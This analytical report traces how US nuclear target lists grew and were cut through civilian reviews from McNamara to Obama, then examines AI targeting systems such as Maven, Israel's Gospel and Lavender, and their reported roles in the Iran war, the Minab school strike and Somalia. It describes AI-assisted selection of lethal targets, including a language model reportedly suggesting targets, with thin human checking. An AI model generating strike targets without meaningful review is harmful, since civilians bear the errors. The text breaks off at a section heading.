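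McNamara also capped land-based missiles at 1,000, though the air force had asked for 2,000, according to Kaplan in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*. To defend the cap he needed a measure of how much was enough, and he chose "assured destruction", the ability to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population even after a Soviet first strike. Kaplan calls this a political device for curbing the air force's demands. McNamara told President Johnson in a secret memorandum that it did not describe how the United States would fight. Planners aimed only a few hundred of their several thousand weapons at cities and industry, and the rest at military targets.

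The ceiling limited the number of missiles but not warheads, so the air force put more warheads on each missile. It adapted a satellite-launching technique to build the MIRV, a missile payload that can send several warheads to different targets. According to Kaplan, the generals offered to accept 1,000 missiles if McNamara approved MIRV, and he agreed. Over the next decade they built 550 missiles with three warheads each and kept 500 with one, for a total of 2,150 warheads. That makes 1,050 missiles, 50 over the ceiling, so if the ceiling held, the total was nearer 2,100 warheads. Either way, the air force ended up with more warheads than if it had received the 2,000 single-warhead missiles it had asked for.

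Rosenberg gives a less cynical reason for MIRV. Officials expected the Soviet Union to deploy missile defenses, and extra warheads would help overwhelm them. By the time McNamara left office in 1968, he was himself calling for nearly 6,000 independently targeted missile warheads by 1976. Whatever the motive, limiting missiles did little to limit warheads. The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea by about 1970. In 1991 GAO counted 1,592, but they could carry 7,506 warheads.

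McNamara did much less about the targets. He wanted a more flexible war plan and, as he left office, called the lack of one a main weakness of the American posture. But Rosenberg finds that he put little effort into making the Joint Chiefs or the planners in Omaha refine the plan. The Chiefs and the planners therefore still decided what to do with the additional warheads.

### More options in the plan

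McNamara's main change to the plan was SIOP-63, which replaced one all-out attack with five cumulative options. The smallest struck nuclear forces, the next added other military targets, and the largest added cities and industry. A president could also hold back attacks on China, on Eastern Europe, or on the leadership in Moscow and Beijing, so that someone would be left to negotiate with. SAC protested that any forces held in reserve might not survive. Critics later called the plan "five options for massive retaliation", and its basic design lasted until the mid-1970s.

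Figures for 1971 in Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, support the critics.

| Type of attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70 percent of urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
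| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All categories | 4,000 | 6,400 |

A president who chose the smallest option to show restraint would still have used 3,200 nuclear weapons, three quarters as many as in the largest option and almost as many as in the whole of SIOP-62.

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, received their first briefing on the plan a week after taking office in January 1969, and it startled them. Kissinger, who called the plan the "horror strategy", began asking for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs answered that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. In March 1970 Kissinger went to SAC headquarters to learn more. SAC's commander reported that his staff had deliberately avoided discussing "certain aspects of the SIOP".

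In January 1974, Nixon finally signed a directive ordering a wide range of limited options. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued the detailed guidance that April. The first plan based on it took effect early in 1976, after Nixon had resigned and seven years after the briefing that had prompted the effort.

Schlesinger's guidance also kept the large attacks. Its goal was moderate damage to about 70 percent of the facilities that supported the Soviet or Chinese war economy, and it allowed a damage expectancy of 90 percent or more. The guidance added the limited options to these attacks, and according to Kaplan even the most limited would have used a couple of hundred weapons. General John Meyer, who then commanded SAC, doubted that the Soviet Union would recognize any attack of more than a few missiles as limited.

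There was a good case for the options, because a threat to destroy an entire country over a small war is hard to believe, but adding them did not require anyone to remove a target. Another review, in 1977–79, changed the kind of target. *US Nuclear Employment Strategy* (2022), by the former Pentagon official Franklin Miller, describes how that review shifted attention to what Soviet leaders valued, such as their own survival, their security forces and their army. By 1985 the target base had reached about 16,000 installations. The National Security Archive notes that presidents from the 1960s to the 1980s kept trying to guide the planners, but that civilians did not scrutinize the planners' work.

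### What Congress and its auditors could see

Congress controlled the budget but could not examine the calculations behind it. Kaplan says Congress routinely approved SAC's requests, at a time when no part of the war plan was public. When Congress's auditors at GAO prepared the 1991 fact sheet on targeting at the request of Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich, the Pentagon did not show the auditors the policy documents or the details of the plan.

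That limit seriously affected the fact sheet. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney's review of the war plan ended in May 1991, while GAO was finishing its work, but officials gave the auditors no details of it. The fact sheet, published in September, therefore describes an orderly process with regular oversight by "select individuals" in the Secretary's office, and includes no mention of the excesses that Cheney's reviewers had found. The Pentagon confirmed that the draft was factually accurate, apart from a few minor points.

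GAO also had no way in 1991 to check whether the SIOP overlapped with NATO's nuclear plan, so it had to take the Pentagon's word. An official told the auditors that the Pentagon and NATO had looked for overlaps several years earlier and eliminated them. Franklin Miller, who led Cheney's review, later wrote that NATO aircraft had been assigned targets that American missiles would already have destroyed, and that this had since been fixed. He and the official may have meant the same fix.

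Congress had some indirect influence. In April 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* that criticism from Congress, academics and the press had created pressure for a close look at how planners chose their targets.

### Cheney's review of 1989–91

Kaplan gives the fullest account of that look. Soon after Cheney became Secretary of Defense in 1989, SAC briefed him on the war plan. Cheney asked Franklin Miller, a civilian analyst on his staff, to sit in. (This is not Gerry Miller, the navy planner who worked on the first SIOP.) Franklin Miller had read the official papers on limited options and noticed that the briefing mentioned none.

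Both men also noticed that the plan assigned 725 nuclear weapons to the Soviet transport network. When Cheney asked why, the general giving the briefing shrugged and promised to get back to him, but never did. Cheney then sent Miller to Omaha to review the plan thoroughly and told SAC's officers that Miller had authority to look at everything.

In one case Miller found, planners had assigned 69 warheads to a missile defense site outside Moscow with 68 interceptors. The guidance required the site's destruction with near certainty, and SAC's intelligence staff estimated that each interceptor had a high chance of shooting down a warhead. The planners therefore assigned enough warheads for one to get through even if every interceptor hit. If only half the interceptors had worked, about 35 warheads would have landed. American inspectors learned after the Cold War that the system was useless. The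 planners could not have known that, but they had combined a pessimistic estimate with a very strict damage criterion, and nobody had asked whether the site was worth that many warheads.

Another part of the plan aimed to destroy the Soviet tank army. Planners targeted the tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine that produced the ore. Each target was reasonable on its own, but without the steel mill the mine would have contributed nothing to tank production. Some of SAC's own analysts had already pointed this out. Their nodal analysis, which looked for the few links whose loss would stop a whole system, suggested that a few well-placed warheads would often be enough, but their findings had not changed the plan.

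The most important discovery came during the START negotiations with the Soviet Union, when one of Miller's assistants asked a JSTPS officer whether the proposed cuts would prevent SAC from carrying out its mission. The officer replied that he didn't do that kind of analysis. The JSTPS was not allowed to set requirements or to judge whether an attack of a given size would be effective. It took the weapons SAC had and aimed them at the targets on the list.

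This followed from the air force's decision in 1960 to leave the question of need for a separate discussion, though Kaplan presents it as a revelation, and for Miller's team it evidently was. By 1989 hardly anyone in Washington seems to have remembered that nobody was answering that question. The planners who assigned the weapons could truthfully say that they set no requirements, even though SAC's force planners started from their list.

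Cheney told Miller and a group of Joint Staff officers to go through every weapon and target and work out how many weapons the existing policy needed. According to Kaplan, they concluded that the arsenal could fall from roughly 12,000 weapons to 5,888 without changing the plan's broad aims.

### Comparing the accounts

Franklin Miller contributed a chapter to the memoir of General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in January 1991. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the chapter describes military officials who had "thwarted every effort" by civilians to learn whether the plan followed their wishes. Miller found a target base that was "incoherent and riddled with errors", and so many explosions planned in and around cities that a president could not in practice have spared the cities. The planners did not reveal how many weapons they had aimed at the Moscow area until Miller demanded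 the number, and it astonished Cheney.

Miller's account supports Kaplan's on the planners' secrecy and the disorder in the plan. It is less useful for checking Kaplan's numbers, partly because the Pentagon censored some details of Miller's fight with the targeters. As the Center for Public Integrity describes it, Miller's chapter does not give the figures of 725 weapons, 69 warheads or 5,888, so those rest on Kaplan. But the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the review was changing "overkill" rules, including the use of four or more weapons on one target and needlessly high standards of damage expectancy.

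The accounts disagree about who deserves the credit. Kaplan credits Cheney and Miller. The Los Angeles Times reported that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review, and quoted a former senior officer who said that the nuclear forces had grown "almost mindlessly". Officials told GAO that Cheney and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had started it together. Kaplan's claim that this was the first time anyone from Washington truly scrutinized the plan needs some qualification, because Kistiakowsky had inspected the first SIOP with a letter from Eisenhower, although he had only three days compared with Miller's roughly two years.

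Butler had been one of the officers pushing for reform. In 1989, when he headed strategic plans and policy on the Joint Staff, he told officials planning to double the capacity of the warhead factories that the military would cut its requirements by half. The review had barely started, if at all, so its reviewers may have been working toward a reduction that some people already expected.

Butler was responsible for policy that directed the plan, and his directorate in Washington wrote the 250-page annex that told the planners what to do. But he says in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that nobody gave him full access to the plan until he later took command of SAC.

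As SAC's commander, Butler also directed the JSTPS. He found a plan with 12,500 targets and resolved to examine every one, which he described to Congress as "my sanity check of why a target needs to be struck". By the time he retired in 1994, he says, the number had fallen to 3,000. He also canceled $40 billion of new nuclear weapons programs and recommended taking the bombers off alert.

Neither man changed the rule that damage calculations covered only blast, although it appalled Butler. Miller looked into the problem but did not try to fix it, because he thought there were never enough reliable data to measure other effects, such as fire. The fire research that Vice Admiral Colley canceled might have supplied some of those data.

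### Review, Soviet collapse and treaties

The Soviet alliance broke up during these years, so some of the reduction would have happened without any review. The available figures also measure different things.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kristensen | 16,000 targets, mid-1980s | 7,000 targets, 1991 |
| Los Angeles Times | 8,500 targets and 12,000 weapons | 1,000 to 2,000 or more targets removed by April 1991 |
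| Kaplan | about 12,000 weapons | 5,888 weapons, then about 2,200 after the Soviet collapse |
| Butler | 12,500 targets, 1991 | 3,000 targets, 1994 |

Kristensen's figure of a 9,000-target drop is hard to reconcile with a 1991 Los Angeles Times report that the number of targets in the SIOP had fallen only twice before in 45 years, and never by as much as in the cuts then under way. If the newspaper was right, the plan cannot have dropped from 16,000 targets to 8,500 in the late 1980s. The 16,000 was probably the whole target base, while the 8,500 were the targets planners meant to strike.

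The newspaper's breakdown is the best guide to why targets were deleted, because it dates from before the Soviet Union dissolved. About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern European countries that were no longer enemies, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. The rest were in the Soviet Union, and some had always been dubious, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned backup command posts. Review accounted for up to half of the deletions if the total was 2,000, but political change in Eastern Europe accounted for nearly all of them if the total was only a little over 1,000.

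Review probably reduced the number of weapons more than the number of targets, since lowering a damage criterion or assigning two warheads instead of four requires fewer weapons without removing any targets. But Kaplan's fall from 12,000 to 5,888 may not be due entirely to review. He dates the removal of Eastern European targets to after the Soviet collapse, whereas the Los Angeles Times found that planners had already removed them by April 1991. Some of the reduction may therefore belong in the first drop. The "unchanged" policy was only Reagan's broad directive, since the guidance below it had changed. Still, that directive stayed in force until 1997, by which time the list had shrunk by well over half, so most of the decisions that determined its length were evidently made below the president.

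START I also makes it harder to judge how much the review achieved. The treaty, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, which is close to Kaplan's figure of 5,888. But its counting rules were generous, and the Los Angeles Times expected it to leave the United States with about 9,000 actual weapons. If Kaplan's figure counts actual weapons, as his comparison with 12,000 implies, the review cut about 3,000 more than the treaty was expected to. If it counts accountable warheads, the reviewers may have done little more than show that the military could accept a limit the negotiators had already chosen.

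Kaplan is wrong that START set a maximum of 2,200 weapons, the reviewers' final figure. Even START II, signed in January 1993, allowed 3,500, and a range of 2,000 to 2,500 did not appear until the 1997 framework for a START III treaty. His broader point, that commanders accepted deep cuts more easily because they had already seen the analysis, is still plausible.

President Bush also made large cuts without waiting for a treaty or a target review. Brookings (2016) lists the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from the battlefield and from most naval vessels among the steps that Bush took and President Clinton continued. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Cheney ordered a very small group of senior officials to review the war plans again, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Experts inside and outside the government were surprised that Bush had not ordered a wider policy review,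 because they thought the questions went beyond the Pentagon's expertise. Butler's reduction to 3,000 targets comes from this later period. His own scrutiny and the Soviet collapse both helped shorten the list, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

### STRATCOM's own studies

Bush's unilateral cuts left nuclear planners uncertain about what forces they would have, and the newly created STRATCOM set out to settle the question itself. Kristensen obtained declassified parts of six studies and briefings that SAC and STRATCOM produced between 1991 and 1996, and concludes that these documents strongly shaped both American nuclear forces and the arms control agenda.

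In November 1992 STRATCOM briefed Cheney on its "preferred force structure", which became the basis for the American position under START II. The following year, its Sun City study compared nine possible forces, including the one it had already recommended, Option 1. Sun City gave the alternatives a "penalty for capability lost as compared to Option 1", so any smaller force started at a disadvantage, and Option 1 came out best. STRATCOM looked at the smallest forces mainly to learn what was needed to cover shorter target lists, such as one for China.

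Les Aspin, Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, wanted to fundamentally reform nuclear policy. But Clinton had endorsed the START II force on taking office, and the Pentagon invited STRATCOM to contribute at almost every step of the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review. The review largely adopted STRATCOM's preferred force. In 1996 a STRATCOM paper advised against going below 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, and in March 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed on that range for START III.

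Kristensen does not claim that STRATCOM dictated policy, and STRATCOM lost some arguments. It lobbied in 1994 for more nuclear planning against China but could not put China back into the SIOP until 1998. The studies mainly set a minimum size for the force. They did not restore the Cold War requirement, since STRATCOM's preferred force was less than a third of the size of the 1990 arsenal. STRATCOM also reasonably argued that a small force needs more flexible weapons than a large one. Pentagon civilians had wanted a single command that could analyze the whole force impartially, but the command that would operate the weapons had again become the main source of analysis on how many it needed.

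### The review under Obama

Barack Obama signed the New START treaty in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and then asked how much further the United States could safely go. Every couple of weeks for four months, officials from the Pentagon and the National Security Council met General Robert Kehler, the head of STRATCOM, to go through the weapons and targets again. Jim Miller, the Pentagon civilian who led the team, knew what Franklin Miller had done twenty years earlier. (They are not related.)

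Kaplan reports that they took each category of target and asked whether STRATCOM had to hit all of it or only some, and whether fewer weapons would do. Kehler explained that destroying a particular target with 90 percent certainty would take two warheads, while 75 percent would take one, and he told the civilians the choice was theirs. This was a large change from 1970, when SAC kept parts of the plan from Kissinger.

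Jim Miller concluded that the limit could fall by about a third, to 1,000 warheads, and Kehler agreed. Miller thought even this left a good deal of overkill. But Kehler and the Joint Chiefs would not publicly endorse the cut unless Russia made an equal one in a new treaty, and Obama accepted the condition. He believed the country would be secure with 1,000 warheads whatever Russia did, but he thought a unilateral cut would give up his bargaining power, and he knew Congress would not support it.

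The review lowered the requirement, but no new treaty followed, and Russia's refusal to match a cut was enough to keep the weapons in place. The Pentagon's 2013 employment strategy included a reduction of up to one third, to be negotiated with Russia. The 2020 version dropped that goal and advised against any unilateral cuts, according to Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official who spoke at the same symposium as Franklin Miller. Obama had also promised to seek money to "modernize or replace" the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, in order to win the Senate's approval of New START.

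### What the successful reviews had in common

The people who lowered requirements from inside the plan could see all of it, including which weapon was aimed at each target. Franklin Miller and Butler had that access, and Kehler went through the same material with Obama's officials. Kissinger and GAO did not have it. But access alone was not enough. Kistiakowsky had seen much of the first SIOP, but he reported to a president who was about to leave office. By contrast, Cheney stayed more than three years after ordering his review, and Butler could give the planners orders himself.

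The successful reviewers also asked what each target and each weapon was for. Nixon's officials mostly asked for more options, which the planners could supply without giving anything up. It mattered too that the successful reviewers could change targets, damage criteria and weapons together. McNamara controlled the number of missiles but did little about the targets, and the missiles were then fitted with more warheads.

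Senior officers supported the reviewers in both 1989 and 2011, and some of the best criticism came from within the planning organization. SAC's analysts already knew that the tank targets were redundant, but they had no one with the authority to act on it.

Circumstances also helped reduce the lists. Both line-by-line reviews took place when the threat from Moscow seemed to be receding, and the first coincided with budget cuts. The main exception is McNamara's production limit, which he imposed while Soviet forces were growing. So there is little evidence that a review could cut a target list as deeply while an adversary was building up its forces.

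The changes in 1991 did not create a lasting outside check. Within about eighteen months of the review's end, STRATCOM was defining the preferred force. Kaplan describes no comparable civilian examination of the list until Obama's, about twenty years later.

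## What do AI targeting tools do now, and have they lengthened target lists?

Franklin Miller's team took about two years to review a nuclear target list that changed once a year. In the conventional wars of the 2020s, armed forces have used AI to do in minutes some targeting work that used to take hours or days.

An army may hit more places after adopting this software because its target list is longer, because it is working through the same list faster, or because its government has ordered it to fight a bigger war. Published figures usually count strikes, which can rise for any of these reasons.

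### How the software works

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply AI to drone video and other surveillance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, dates the program's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, relying on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google worked on the project at first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

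The army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licenses by early 2026.

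AI targeting tools first use computer vision software to scan video and images and mark what look like vehicles or enemy personnel. The software makes many mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

The system then merges these detections with other information, such as radar tracks, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and social media posts. A second source can confirm or correct a doubtful detection. But if an old intelligence file labels a building a barracks, merging the data passes that label on to everyone who uses the system.

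The software can use this combined picture to suggest possible targets, which a person may then nominate for the strike list. It also helps rank them. An officer directing a corps's artillery might see the likely threats, the order in which to attack them, and the units best placed to do it.

The next step is to match targets to weapons, and Maven can take munitions and fuel into account. As in nuclear planning, the choice of weapons depends on how much damage the commander wants. Putting a building out of use temporarily may take a different weapon, or fewer weapons, than making it permanently unusable.

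Once a person approves a strike, Maven can send the target information and the order to fire directly to the artillery's computer system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. After the strike, analysts use the software to help assess the damage, and in an air campaign their reports feed into the next target list.

People still make several of the decisions. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). Commanders decide which ones to strike, and military lawyers examine the lists. Reviewers normally recheck targets chosen in advance in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). American doctrine makes vetting the underlying intelligence optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

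Language models are a recent addition. Albergotti reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude scanned and summarized documents within Maven, and that such models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions. The Decoder describes a larger role, in which Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Both accounts could be right if Claude drew candidates from existing intelligence files and people chose among them. Neither reports how many of the 1,000 targets were new to the military's list, so they don't show whether Claude made it longer.

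### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect concerns staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

This measures labor per target, so it doesn't show that anyone's list got longer. A commander could produce the same list with a hundredth of the staff, or keep the staff and produce far more targets. The comparison also spans nineteen years in which much besides AI changed, including communications and ordinary software. It leaves out the people who supply the intelligence, too. Albergotti's sources described thousands of people gathering information and studying satellite photographs to build target lists before a war.

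The corps's work mainly concerned artillery and missiles. Air strikes are harder to plan because each one may need a particular aircraft, crew, escort and refueling tanker. The military's standard cycle for planning them still takes 72 hours. Planners spend about 24 of those hours developing, nominating and ranking targets, and recently they have done most of this coordination with spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several AI tools for parts of the air cycle but none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

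They also point out that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. They propose extending Maven to keep a draft ammunition order up to date, based partly on the targets already in the system. A commander would review the draft before sending it. The extension does not exist yet, but it would connect a target list to a request for weapons much more directly than the nuclear planning process did.

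### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The clearest claims that AI has lengthened a target list come from Israel. Its army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender to identify people as suspected members of armed groups.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, gave the most quoted figures for the Gospel in an interview later that year. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase in the rate of producing targets.

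The figure of 50 targets a year can't describe what the army could do in wartime. In *A Mass Assassination Factory*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2023) compiled the army's totals for successive wars in Gaza. In 2014 the army struck at least 5,266 targets, which would have taken more than a century to find at that rate. Kochavi was probably comparing a peacetime average, or one kind of target, with the output of a system running during a war.

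| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Kochavi said the system was already producing 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war. Yet the army struck fewer targets a day in that war than in 2008–09 or 2012. The big increase came in 2023, after Hamas's attack of 7 October. Israel now aimed to destroy Hamas, and according to Abraham's sources the army had also loosened its limits on harming civilians. The army may have needed the software to strike 429 targets a day, since it couldn't keep that up for weeks without a large supply of targets, but it had the software in 2021 and did not strike at that pace.

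The Lavender system provides better evidence about the target list itself. For *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said that before the war the army had reserved the category of "human target", a person it might kill at home, for senior commanders. After 7 October it extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. This change in guidance would have lengthened the list even if analysts had compiled it by hand. Lavender made it practical to apply the new definition to a whole population.

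The length of the list then depended on the score at which someone counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when there were too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. If this is accurate, it is direct evidence that the list grew to meet demand, because lowering the threshold added names without any new information about those people.

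The officers also described very little checking. For junior militants, they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. A check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One person could review all the names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work, to spend an hour on each.

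The army had a separate limit on how many civilians it would accept killing. The officers said it was 15 or 20 for a junior militant and more than 100 for some senior commanders. This limit affects the number of strikes more than the number of names on the list, because raising it lets the army attack people already listed in places where it would previously have held back.

The army disputed much of this account. It told *The Guardian* in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

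If the army is right, the 37,000 were closer to a target base than to a strike list, like the entries in the old *Bombing Encyclopedia*. The two accounts differ mainly on how much checking was done before someone in the database was struck. The Brennan Center notes that media investigations found the army had not sufficiently corroborated targets recommended by AI. Those findings rest largely on anonymous officers, but their accounts are specific and broadly agree. The army's general description of its procedures doesn't show how long anyone spent on each name.

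### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that American forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of their campaign, Operation Epic Fury, an average of 500 a day. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. The number of strikes can exceed the number of targets because a single target may take several strikes.

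Officials gave AI much of the credit. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI cut work that had taken hours or even days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials described using Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

A rate of 500 strikes a day is high, but it doesn't prove that AI was needed. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the ordinary air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time. AI could still have helped planners sustain the pace with fewer people, or change the plan at shorter notice.

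There is much less evidence that AI lengthened the list. Albergotti's sources said that Central Command maintained a target list compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, many of the fixed sites that American forces attacked were on the list before Maven existed. Strike counts don't show how many targets were on the list before Central Command adopted Maven or how many nominations the software prompted afterwards, and both numbers are necessary to measure its effect.

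If 2,000 people each worked twelve hours a day on 500 daily targets, they could spend a combined 48 hours on each target. Twenty people could spend a combined total of about 29 minutes. Central Command's actual staffing was surely different, and software can do some of the checking. But if a command cuts its staff as far as Maven allows while striking hundreds of targets a day, its people can give each target very little attention.

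### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. The chair of a UN fact-finding mission put the number at more than 168 (UN News, 2026).

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk cruise missile, and that it struck the school individually during an attack on 12 other structures in the compound. A stray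 missile is therefore unlikely, and somebody had probably chosen the building as an aimpoint.

A preliminary military investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

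These findings come from leaks and unnamed officials. In May, Cooper said the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Democratic senators wrote in a July letter that the investigation had reportedly been with senior Pentagon officials since April (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

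No public evidence shows that AI picked out the school as a target. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the list for missing both the changes in the images and public information about the school. The timing supports their account, because the database was already wrong by 2019, years before the campaign.

AI could also have contributed if Maven moved the site up the list, so that it was attacked on the first day. Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets through the process faster than people can validate them. That is plausible, but more time might not have exposed the error, since earlier reviewers with more time had missed it. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting or asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which reviewers normally request only when something looks odd.

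People most likely put the building on the list and left it there, and AI may have helped the strike go ahead with less checking. Only the first claim has good evidence.

The analyst's 2019 note is the important document for the length of target lists because it should have taken a target off the list. American nuclear planners also found it easier to add targets based on new intelligence than to remove them. Merging data faster would not have helped in Minab as long as the correction sat in a tool with no link to the official database. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command has since had Maven changed to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence, but the software still cannot correct the official database.

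### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, published with The Intercept in November 2026, is a rare attempt to compare a campaign before and after the military introduced AI. It covers alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived in December 2017. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

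| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike.

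The increase in harm per strike may be due to chance. The proportions imply that roughly 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With so few cases, a difference this large between the proportions would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The study's main weakness is that the rules for strikes were loosened at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Most of the study's "before" period came before these changes, but its last nine months or so, up to December 2017, came after them. Nobody outside the military knows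 which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi couldn't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so differences in how the Bureau and Airwars found and recorded incidents could also affect the comparison. The same page gives a low estimate of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, fewer than the minimum of 104 that the new study counts in four years. The Airwars figure covers only declared or likely American strikes, while the study covers alleged ones and probably includes some with weaker evidence of American responsibility.

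Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. If it did protect civilians in Somalia, the effect was too small to offset everything else that changed.

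The first Maven models were poor at detecting objects. According to Manson's book, their accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

One case in Syria shows more directly how detection can add a target. In October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm and later told NPR that they were farm laborers going home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Without the software, the vehicle might never have become a target.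 How often this happened is unknown, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still secret.

Longer records from Somalia suggest that the number of strikes depended more on the president than on software. Common Dreams cites counts by the journalist Dave DeCamp: 48 American airstrikes in Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Biden's four years. A single year of Trump's second term had at least 96. The annual average under Biden was about 80 percent below the 2019 figure, even though Maven was spreading through the armed forces during those years. The software may still have made it easier to find targets when a president wanted more strikes.

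## Is AI entering nuclear planning, and are nuclear requirements rising again?

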